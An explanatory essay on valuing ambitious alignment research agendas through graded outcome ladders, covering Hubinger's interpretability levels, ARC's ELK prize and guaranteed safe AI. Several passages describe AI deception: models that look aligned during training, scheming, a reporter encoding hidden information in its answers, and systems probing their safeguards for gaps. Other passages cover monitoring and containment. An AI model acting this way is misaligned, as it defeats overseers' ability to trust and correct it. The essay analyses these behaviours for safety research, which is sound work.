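# Graded outcomes and payoff distributions in estimates of ambitious alignment research

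## What a success-or-failure estimate assumes

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds such work, lists two problems in *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

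Much alignment research is incremental. Researchers find inputs that make a current model misbehave, change its training, and test it again. An ambitious agenda is a research programme that aims at a general solution to a central alignment problem but is likely to fall short.

Work on formal safety guarantees is one example. Its proponents want to prove that a system's actions will keep risk within a stated bound, given a mathematical model of the world and a written specification of harm. The UK funder ARIA runs a programme of this kind. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) lists "guaranteed safe AI" among the priorities of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances.

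Full reverse-engineering of neural networks is another ambitious goal in alignment research. Training, not an engineer, sets the billions of numbers inside a network, so even its developers cannot tell from them why it acts as it does. Researchers aim to break the network into parts whose function a person can state, until they can explain everything important in its behaviour.

Theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge starts from the problem that what a model reports can differ from what it represents internally. For example, a model that predicts security footage may represent that a thief has taped a photograph over the lens, while a human viewer sees a quiet room. Researchers want a training method that makes the model report the theft, even though the viewer would have accepted "all is well."

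Funders have to compare ambitious alignment agendas with safer work, and the sums are large. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page where the training programme MATS advertises places with the funder's team.

### One probability times one value

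An expected value is an average over possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying £500 has an expected value of £5, though no holder ever receives £5. For outcomes numbered 1 to n, with probabilities p and values v:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The binary model allows only two outcomes. The agenda succeeds in full, with probability p, and produces value V, or it fails and produces nothing:

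EV = p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V

For alignment work, V is usually a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 2% chance of full success and thinks that full success would cut the risk by 6 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.12 percentage points.

V depends on the state of the world as well as on the research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his probability of AI-caused human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. An agenda can remove at most the risk that would otherwise remain. For someone who shares his view, the maximum V therefore fell about sevenfold, from 45 percentage points to 6.5 (the midpoints of his ranges), although no agenda had become less likely to succeed.

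### A career estimate

One person weighing a career in AI safety published a table of estimates that uses this arithmetic. It starts from scenarios in which AI systems are misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter. In those scenarios, the research community has a 10% chance of averting disaster. Each researcher's share is that 10% divided by the expected number of people in the field, and the worth of a career is that share multiplied by the value of the future. With 1,000 people, the share is 1 in 10,000.

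A commenter objected to the division because the first 500 people probably contribute more than half of what 1,000 would, so a newcomer adds less than the average. If 500 people had a 7% chance of success and 1,000 had a 10% chance, the second 500 would add 3 percentage points, or 0.006 points each, rather than the 0.01 that simple division gives.

The commenter proposed crediting each doubling of the field's cumulative effort with cutting the remaining risk by, say, 5–10%. If headcount is a proxy for effort and the field has 1,000 people, one more researcher would remove between 0.007% and 0.015% of the remaining risk. This is close to the original figure, as the commenter had expected.

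The structure of the estimate changes more than the number does. The original assigns value only if the community averts disaster. In the version with doublings, every increase in effort adds some safety, so the estimate needs no threshold for success. It depends instead on the effect of each doubling, which nobody has measured. Someone who later built a similar calculator around 5% per doubling conceded that the figure had no empirical basis and that the result depended heavily on it. Neither version describes what the researchers would discover, so neither can help a funder choose between a proof technique and a method for reading neural networks.

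### The three assumptions

Multiplying a single probability of success, p, by a single value, V, assumes that one threshold separates success from failure, that outcomes below it are worth nothing, and that all outcomes above it are worth the same.

The threshold for success is hard to place because "solving alignment" has no agreed test. Two people who put its probability at 1% and 20% may be forecasting different events. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, gives separate motivations for safety techniques that work on AI agents near human level and for techniques that could scale to superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. An agenda could succeed near human level but fail to scale. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, told the publication Transformer that the field is still working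 "on easy mode" because current models are not really superhuman. A forecaster who means the easier standard should give a higher p and a lower V than one who means the harder one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thinks companies must make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to levels that people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. Giving zero value to everything below such a threshold has odd results. Suppose the starting risk is 10%, the standard is a millionfold reduction, and researchers achieve a thousandfold reduction. They have brought the risk down to 0.01%, but a binary estimate would give their work no value because it missed the standard by a factor of a thousand.

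Zero is sometimes the right value for a partial success. Open Philanthropy warns that most of the techniques that might protect early transformative AI rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely. A method that works only until AI can do so may just postpone a disaster. The value of the delay depends on whether developers can learn from failures along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI threatens extinction, fears that there is too little time to iterate before human-level AI arrives. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will suffice, argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Zero is much easier to defend on Yudkowsky's view. If Garriga-Alonso is right, a method that fails at some level of capability still protects people below that level and gives researchers evidence for the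 next attempt.

An estimate that values failure at zero also leaves out possible harm. A weak result can give developers false confidence, or make a product easier to sell and so speed up the development that worried the researchers.

Full successes also differ from one another, above all in cost. A method that aligns a very capable system at no extra cost and one that makes training ten times as expensive would both count as V, but competing developers might adopt only the cheaper one. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the same call, states a preference for agendas with some chance of matching current language models in compute efficiency, though the funder would also consider more expensive ideas. Timing also matters, since a complete solution loses much of its value if it arrives after developers have deployed the systems it was meant for.

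### Why people still use it

The binary model fits in one line, and a critic can dispute only two numbers, the probability of success p and its value V. An estimate with eight outcomes has sixteen numbers, a probability and a value for each, and critics can argue about the total indefinitely without settling which numbers are wrong.

A success-or-failure estimate is hard to inflate with minor benefits. It values only one outcome, so an advocate has to defend the claim that matters most. If the estimate also counted lesser outcomes, the advocate of a weak agenda could always name modest benefits, such as trained students, useful software or a clearer statement of the problem, and give each a respectable probability. Enough of these would make almost any proposal look worthwhile.

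If partial results do no harm, p × V is also a lower bound on the agenda's value, so a funder who finds that full success alone justifies the grant doesn't need to estimate the value of partial results. The approximation is good when full success supplies nearly all of the value. This is roughly the outlook of EA Funds, a grantmaker that expects most early-stage grants to return little and an occasional very large success to make up for the rest. The approximation is poor for ranking two agendas with similarly small chances of a large success when one of them would produce useful tools even if it failed.

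### Graded results and graded futures

Whether a research result comes in degrees is a separate question from whether the fate of the world does. A common defence of the binary model conflates the two by arguing that humanity either keeps control of AI or does not, so a partial solution counts as a failure.

Suppose that the fate of the world really is all or nothing. Let q₀ be the probability of catastrophe without the research, qᵢ the probability once researchers have reached result i, and W the difference in value between the good future and the bad one. Result i is then worth (q₀ − qᵢ) × W, and the agenda as a whole is worth

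EV = W × [p₁(q₀ − q₁) + p₂(q₀ − q₂) + …]

A partial result can matter even if the future holds only survival or catastrophe, because it can lower the probability of catastrophe. The agenda described earlier has a 2% chance of a full success that cuts the risk by 6 percentage points. Suppose it also has a 30% chance of a partial result that cuts the risk by half a point. Full success then contributes 0.12 points to the expected reduction and the partial result contributes 0.15, so the binary model would miss more than half of the total.

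Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, with a probability that depends on how much effort goes into preventing it. He has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%, and that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Because his figure covers politics and spending as well as research, it supports the general argument that more effort lowers the risk but doesn't give a value for any particular research result.

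The formula allows for the serious objection that qᵢ may equal q₀. A capable system that is searching for a way around its safeguards will exploit any gap that remains, so closing two gaps out of three may change very little. Anyone who assigns value to a partial result has to explain which catastrophes it would prevent while the other gaps stay open.

A research outcome can also be binary while its effects are graded. A theorem is either proved or not, but the futures it affects could range from extinction, through permanent loss of human control, to survival with much of the world's promise lost. Representing that range requires replacing W with several values. Choosing them means judging how good each future is, which doesn't determine how much credit a half-finished proof deserves.

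### How funders describe ambitious work

Funders often describe ambitious projects in terms of success and failure. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for ambitious AI safety initiatives that was live in September 2026, tells prospective founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and that they could solve one.

The value of other grants depends on circumstances outside the project. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund that AISI set up. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that the company wanted to fund ideas that would still be useful if currently favoured methods fail to scale. Such work may have a large V if current methods fail and a small one otherwise, so a single V has to average over both cases. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment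 Project*, the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. Few projects of that size could complete an ambitious agenda alone, so nearly all of them would score close to zero if each were judged by its chance of full success.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call comes closest to the binary model. Under the heading "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", Open Philanthropy invited entirely new agendas because existing directions might prove insufficient or rest on confused assumptions. It set a high bar because the topic had "failed to make clear progress". It also offered planning grants of three or six months to develop a proposal. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a thread about the call on the forum LessWrong, did not expect much to come of the moonshots item.

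Two of the criteria correspond closely to p and V. Applicants had to make a strong case that the agenda's central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for real-world feedback. They also had to explain how, "if all the research bets pay off", the work would mitigate or avoid scheming, in which an AI system deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals.

That condition covers a small part of what could happen. Suppose an agenda rests on four independent bets, each with a 60% chance of succeeding. All four succeed about 13% of the time, and all fail about 3% of the time. In the remaining 84%, the researchers end up with one, two or three working pieces of a larger plan. The moonshot criteria did not require applicants to say what those pieces would be worth.

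## How an outcome ladder is built

An outcome ladder is an ordered list of outcomes, called tiers, that runs from no usable result to full success. A research programme's tier is the best result it has reached by a stated date. Each tier, including those short of full success, has its own probability and value.

The tiers have to be mutually exclusive, so that a programme ends on no more than one of them. A team that proves a general theorem has usually proved special cases on the way, but under the "best result" rule it counts only in the higher tier. The tiers also have to be exhaustive, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The bottom tier covers any outcome that fits nowhere else, such as a project that closes early. If the research could do harm, the ladder also needs a tier with a negative value below that one.

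Each tier should be worth more than the one beneath it. The ladder also needs a date, because a guarantee by 2028 and a guarantee by 2040 have different probabilities and different values. An outsider should be able to tell from the available evidence which tier the programme reached. "A better understanding of deception" is too vague for that, so a tier should be closer to "two outside teams have used the tool to find a flaw planted in a model they did not train".

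### Milestones, readiness levels and benefits

Milestones are stages in time, such as hiring four people by March or finishing a prototype by December. A project that keeps to its schedule passes every milestone, but stopping at one may leave nothing anyone can use. A milestone can serve as a tier only if the programme could end there and still have produced something of value.

Readiness levels grade the maturity of a technology. NASA's scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in operation. A funder could use the scale to grade the current state of a tool for inspecting neural networks. The grade would not measure the tool's chance of further progress or its value, since a trivial tool can be at level 9 and an important one at level 3.

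One agenda can produce several benefits at once, such as a theorem, a software library and ten trained researchers. The probabilities of its benefits can therefore add up to more than 1, unlike the probabilities of its tiers.

### Two ways to add up the same ladder

Number the tiers from 0 to n, and let T be the tier on which the programme ends. If tier i has probability pᵢ and value vᵢ, the expected value is the sum over tiers:

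EV = p₀v₀ + p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ

The same total can be written as a sum over steps. The value of any tier equals the value of tier 0 plus the increments on the way up, so for tier 3:

v₃ = v₀ + (v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂)

Write every tier's value this way and collect the terms. The increment v₂ − v₁ appears in the value of tier 2 and of every tier above it, so its total weight is p₂ + p₃ + … + pₙ. That sum is the exceedance probability P(T ≥ 2), the chance of reaching tier 2 or higher. The same holds for each increment, and v₀ has a weight of 1, which gives:

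EV = v₀ + P(T ≥ 1)(v₁ − v₀) + P(T ≥ 2)(v₂ − v₁) + … + P(T ≥ n)(vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

If the bottom tier is worth nothing, v₀ is zero and the expected value is the sum of P(T ≥ i) × (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁).

An invented agenda, for example, seeks a general safety guarantee for AI systems. A proof in a toy setting counts as one unit of value.

| Tier | Probability | Value | Probability × value | Chance of this tier or higher | Value added by the step | Chance × added value |
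|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Nothing usable | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1. A proof in a toy setting | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2. A component others adopt | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 9 | 1.35 |
| 3. A guarantee in one domain | 0.04 | 100 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 90 | 4.50 |
| 4. A general guarantee | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 900 | 9.00 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 15.25 | | | 15.25 |

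A binary model would include only the general guarantee, which contributes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The partial tiers add 5.25, about a third of the total of 15.25.

The general guarantee contributes 10 to the sum over tiers but 9 to the sum over steps. If somebody proved that a general guarantee is impossible, the programmes that would have reached one would stop at a guarantee in one domain, which is worth 100. Each would lose 900 rather than 1,000, so the agenda's expected value would fall by 9, to 6.25.

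This makes the sum over steps the more useful form for deciding where to put extra effort. If the chance of reaching at least a guarantee in one domain rises by one percentage point and the other exceedance probabilities stay fixed, this adds 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 to the sum. The same increase in the chance of reaching at least a toy proof adds 0.01.

The ladder can also be used to update the estimate. If other groups adopt a component before the date, that rules out the two lowest tiers. The remaining tiers had a combined probability of 0.15 and contributed 15 to the expected value, so the expected value rises to 15 ÷ 0.15 = 100, provided the news doesn't change the relative odds of those tiers.

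An estimator can easily mix up the two forms and multiply each exceedance probability by the tier's full value. That gives 16.90, which is too high because a programme that reaches the general guarantee also gets separate credit for the toy proof, the component and the domain guarantee. Adding up overlapping benefits is the same mistake. If a general guarantee would also produce a component with uses of its own, that extra worth belongs in the value of the top tier.

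### Hubinger's eight levels

Few alignment researchers have published anything like a full ladder. Evan Hubinger came close for interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks. His *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) sets out eight levels of progress and what each would allow developers to do.

The levels lie on two axes. One runs from understanding individual parts of a model, through checking a property of the whole model, to checking it in a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training in order to look aligned. The other runs from inspecting a finished model, through explaining how training produced it, to training on the readings of inspection tools without making those readings false. Three positions on each axis would give nine levels, but Hubinger merged two because he expected them to be equally difficult.

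| Level | What researchers could do | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of most trained models | Faster alignment research, with no guarantee of finding deception |
| 2 | Explain most of the important changes during training | Tracing a model's features to the data and methods that caused them |
| 3 | Train on readings about individual parts without spoiling the readings | Enforcing properties of single parts, which does little for alignment alone |
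| 4 | Check whether a non-deceptive model has a given property anywhere | Detecting misalignment other than deception, and perhaps eliciting latent knowledge |
| 5 | Explain how such whole-model properties arise in training | Watching goals develop in non-deceptive models |
| 6 | Train non-deceptive models to have chosen whole-model properties | Fixing those problems, and perhaps blocking the preconditions of deception |
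| 7 | Check whole-model properties even in deceptive models | Identifying deception, though not necessarily removing it |
| 8 | Train deception away | Producing whatever kind of model developers can specify |

Hubinger called level 6 the tipping point at which he would start to believe that solving alignment was "solidly within reach". He thought developers might prevent deception without detecting it, by training a model so that it lacks something deception requires, such as the ability to plan far ahead. This works only if deception does require whatever the model lacks.

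The levels describe what partial success would permit in far more detail than most proposals do, but they don't yet form an outcome ladder. Hubinger attached no dates, probabilities or numerical values to them. He presented each level as either solved or unsolved, though he expected that none would really be binary, and he admitted that it was unclear what "really solved" would mean. An outsider would also need to know which models count, because a method that reaches level 6 on tiny image classifiers may be useless on a large language model.

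His levels also show that a tier may be worth little by itself. Levels 4 and 5 work only on models that aren't deceptive. A developer with nothing better couldn't tell whether a model was deceptive, and so wouldn't know whether to trust the readings.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, paid for partial answers to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows, such as the presence of the thief behind the taped photograph. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants proposed ways to train an honest model, and ARC's researchers tried to break each proposal by describing a situation in which a model trained that way would still give false answers.

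ARC published the counterexamples it already had. A proposal that survived all of them earned $5,000, even if a new counterexample then defeated it. ARC would pay $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered before if the proposal looked promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea. It offered intermediate sums for promising ideas it had already considered, and for entries that clarified the problem or included new counterexamples.

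The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 (about 16% of proposals) and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 (about 12%). The other 72% won nothing. Nobody won $50,000. Metaculus users had put the chance of such an award at 31% (*Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?*, 2022).

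One popular family of proposals shows where ARC drew the line between an honourable mention and a prize. These proposals rewarded the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions, when its answers helped another AI do some task. True answers should be helpful, but a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in the phrasing of its answers without changing their meaning. ARC thought that some way of doing this was essentially always available, so proposals that failed in this way received only an honourable mention. Some entrants prevented it by stripping out the phrasing and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. Their proposals won prizes because ARC could break them only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world, that the reporter could encode information in invented details about things nobody could observe, such as events on the far side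 of the Moon.

As a ladder, the prize had several faults. The standard became stricter during the contest because entries had to survive each new counterexample ARC posted, so the same idea could earn $5,000 in January and nothing in February. The highest award required less than a full solution, and there was no separate tier for a full solution. ARC made the awards at its own discretion and later acknowledged "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Outsiders could check who had received money, but the rules did not give them enough information to determine which entries should have won.

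One of ARC's main aims was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute. A $5,000 award may have paid for an entrant's education as much as for the idea, so the award amounts were not estimates of value either.

### What has happened since 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not develop a winning proposal into a solution. A later paper on the presumption of independence addressed the more basic problem of how to estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC described this work as central to its approach to ELK at the time. It now wants to explain a network's behaviour well enough to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the network to lower that estimate.

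The clearest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of a simple neural network over random inputs. The usual method, sampling, runs many inputs through the network and averages the outputs. Without running any inputs, the ARC researchers summarised the distribution of activity at one layer, calculated how the next layer would transform it, and continued to the output. For networks of fixed depth, under certain assumptions, they proved that their method reaches a small enough target error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100.

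These networks had random weights and had not been trained. In the five-tier example, the result would count as a proof in a toy setting. Good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models", according to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, and existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

Other parts of the plan are further behind. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, lists five ingredients:

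- estimators that do not rely on sampling
- tools that identify structure as training adds it to a network
- a way to handle real-world data
- a definition of the behaviour to aim for
- optionally, a test of whether an output looks good for the right reasons

Only the estimators have advanced much. The researcher wrote that, for the tools that identify structure, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem.

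The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also changed how it rewards outside work. Its 2026 contest ranks entries by their error in estimating the output of random networks, under a limit on computation. The final ranking depends on a fresh private run of each team's program, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. The task became harder in June, when the networks went from 8 layers to 32 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). A tier defined by such a score is much easier to check than one that depends on whether a proposal seems promising, but entrants can game the score. ARC warned them that they could hack the program that counts operations, and it made them responsible for not doing so.

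Evidence from ARC suggests that Hubinger's upper levels remain distant. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, said he could measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but could not predict the rate by analysing the network. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) saw no hope of such an explanation any time soon. His remark is hard to reconcile with success at level 4 or above on leading models. It doesn't show how far researchers have got with level 1, which concerns individual parts of a model and doesn't require this kind of prediction.

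Hubinger suspected that researchers could understand a deceptive model only by following how training produced it, and that guess has gained support. The ARC researcher's account takes a similar view because someone could, in principle, scramble a finished network so thoroughly that inspecting it would reveal only its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it.

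Christiano also published an estimate that mixes full and partial success. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He set three conditions for achieving them: ARC can find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, its methods also work for models trained on real-world data, and it can use the resulting estimates to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Including "other smaller paths to impact", he thought ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He did not say how much of that 0.4-point reduction came from the smaller paths. An outcome ladder would need a probability and a value for each of those paths, including a programme that meets only the first condition.

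### Results that cannot be ranked

Some partial results, such as Hubinger's levels 3 and 4, don't fit into a single order because neither includes the other. One team might have tools that survive training but apply only to individual parts of a model. Another might be able to check the whole model, but only with tools that would stop working if anyone trained on their readings. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have a similar difficulty because they grade a system's world model, specification and proof on separate scales.

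A ladder used to calculate expected value has to rank results by what they are worth, so difficulty is a poor way to decide which of two results ranks higher. Hubinger thought level 7 was harder than level 6, but level 7 would only let developers identify deception, while level 6 might let them prevent it.

If two results can occur independently, the estimator can list four outcomes: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. The sum over tiers works without ranking these outcomes, because they only have to be exclusive and exhaustive. The sum over steps still gives the right total in any order, but some steps will have negative values and "this tier or higher" will have no useful meaning.

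Each additional result doubles the number of combinations, so an agenda with four independent bets has sixteen. An estimator can merge combinations of similar value into one tier. The tier's probability is the sum of their probabilities, and its value is the average of their values, weighted by probability. People who value the results differently may still rank the tiers differently.

### Split tiers and low tiers

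Splitting a tier should leave the total unchanged. If an advocate divides the general guarantee in the example into a cheap version and a costly one, the two must share its probability of 0.01. The cheap version might have a probability of 0.004 and a value of 1,600, and the costly one a probability of 0.006 and a value of 600. Together they still contribute 10.

But when people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities often add up to more than they gave the whole. If the advocate assigns 0.01 to each version, takes the extra 0.01 from "nothing usable" and keeps the average value at 1,000, the total rises from 15.25 to 25.25, although nothing about the research has changed. Asking for the exceedance probability first guards against this, because the forecaster commits to a 1% chance of any general guarantee before dividing it between the versions.

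Tiers can also start so low that almost any result counts as a success. Suppose the advocate adds "a published paper" below the toy proof, values it at 0.5, and moves 0.50 of the 0.60 probability on "nothing usable" to it. The expected value rises by only 0.25, but the stated chance of some success rises from 40% to 90%. For a weak agenda with almost no chance of reaching the upper tiers, that 0.25 could be most of the total expected value.

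The bottom tier, tier 0, should be what the same people and money would have produced on an ordinary project, and only value above that should count. Most research teams publish papers and train students whatever they work on, so these outputs belong in tier 0. Anything a programme has already achieved belongs there too. A ladder drawn up today for ARC's agenda should not give credit for beating sampling on wide random networks, because the probability of that result is now 1 and further funding cannot raise it.

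## Partial guarantees, restricted settings and working components

An ambitious agenda can produce something usable and still miss its aim if its safety claim is too weak, it covers too few systems, or it depends on parts that nobody has built.

| Kind of result | What researchers have | What they must add |
|---|---|---|
| Partial guarantee | A proved or quantified safety claim weaker than the one they sought | A tighter bound, assumptions that are easier to trust, or more confidence |
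| Restricted-setting result | A result that meets the full standard, but only for small models, special architectures or one domain | The same result for the systems that matter |
| Component-level success | One working part of a planned system | The missing parts, and evidence that they work together |

A result can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, a theorem about a tiny network may also give a looser bound than intended. The definition of its tier should then state both shortfalls, because fixing one would not fix the other.

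### Guarantees about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building safety guarantees from a mathematical world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces either a proof that the system meets it or a bound on the probability of a violation.

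For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model would describe how the grid responds to switching. The specification might forbid overloading any line. The verifier would have to show that the AI's switching plan never overloads a line, or does so with at most a stated probability.

Each part has its own scale of levels, and level 0 means that the part is missing or provides no guarantee.

| Part | Scale | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
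|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0–7 | 1: human judges rely on intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
| Verifier | 0–10 | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

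Dalrymple and colleagues ordered the levels on each scale by how much safety each would provide if achieved, so the order doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to achieve them. The scales allow 6 × 8 × 11 = 528 combinations, and one system can mix levels, for example with an exact model of its sensors and a loose one of the people around it. An estimator would have to merge most of these combinations to get a usable set of graded outcomes.

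Levels 7, 8 and 9 of the verifier scale distinguish an estimate from a bound. Suppose a system has a million equally likely inputs and causes harm on an unknown number of them.

At level 9, the verifier returns a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. If it returns 0.1%, the probability of harm according to the world model is 0.1% or less. A proof that harm is impossible is the special case in which the bound is zero.

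At level 8, the verifier searches for failures, and a formula gives how much of the input space it has covered. If it has covered 600,000 of 1,000,000 inputs without finding a failure, at most 400,000 harmful inputs can remain, so the probability of harm is at most 40%. The user can stop there or run a longer search, which lowers this bound at a known rate.

At level 7, the verifier first searches the inputs most likely to cause failures and would eventually cover every input, but no formula describes its progress. After a week without a failure, the user has an estimate close to zero but doesn't know how wrong it could be. The estimate is certain to be correct only in the limit of an endless search.

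The framework's definition of a guaranteed safe system allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, although Dalrymple and colleagues also write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. A tier called "a quantitative guarantee" would therefore cover very different results unless the level were specified.

Even at level 9, the bound applies only within the world model. Let δ be the bound on harm if the model is right, and m the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then:

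P(harm) ≤ δ + m

Harm can occur when the model holds, with probability at most δ, or when the model is wrong, which has probability at most m. If δ is one in a million and m is 1%, the bound on the probability of harm is just over 1%. Cutting δ to one in a billion would barely lower this bound, and a developer who quotes δ but forgets m may take risks that the proof doesn't justify.

Errors in the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A property proved within the model then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid controller makes one decision a minute and ε is 1 in 10,000. The minimum probability that the property holds is about 87% over a day and 36% over a week. A 99% guarantee for a year would require ε to be about 1 in 52 million.

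### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not work against most of the AI threats people worry about, because it depends on a world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he predicted that researchers would obtain, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs would not crash its onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, so even perfect software would leave roughly 80% of that risk.

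These figures also show that a partial guarantee can be worth a lot. If perfect software removed a fifth of the failures and left the rest unchanged, the failure rate would fall from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are harder to model than a landing because they involve human bodies and minds. He argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

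Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, argued in her 2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs a model that is accurate but not necessarily exact. Her argument relies on sound overapproximation, which means using a model that allows for everything the real system might do and possibly more. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be true and support a proof even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

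To check whether a virus can infect people, Ammann suggests pairing every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling each pair in a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect a person, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, but it would still be sound.

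Ammann answers the argument about precision, because an upper bound doesn't require a precise prediction, but doesn't show that anyone can build the overapproximation. The virus test is sound only if the protein model never misses a pair that would let the virus in. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions that someone could instead use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that guarantees in biology would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

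Another of Ammann's examples has a similar gap. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, the approximation has no certified limit on its error, and a sound guarantee would need one.

Her protection against a faulty model is a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a cautious backup when they diverge. The backup also makes verification easier. The verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and show that the backup could still recover the system from there, rather than prove that an advanced controller is safe indefinitely.

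Monitoring can be useful even when a safety guarantee is real, because it checks for failures in the assumptions behind the guarantee. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore went too far in objecting that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But monitoring helps only if a safe fallback exists and the error shows up before the damage is irreversible. A power grid can meet both conditions, but a warning about a pathogen that someone has already released would come too late.

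Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots or to handle problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and other domains where the science is well understood.

However, she also wants to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter on the same post asked how anyone could soundly overapproximate that. Ammann's post proposes restricting what such a system can send out. If the verifier proves that a solution is the only correct one, the AI can only supply it or decline, which leaves it at most one bit of information with which to influence anyone. This condition would exclude work such as writing a business plan, which has no single correct answer, and the commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could meet it.

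Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, provide a practical test of a conditional guarantee. Xavier Leroy built a C compiler called CompCert and proved that its output behaves as the source code requires. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr's team tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware, both of which the proof had assumed to be correct. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, the team had found none of the middle-stage bugs that it found in every other compiler.

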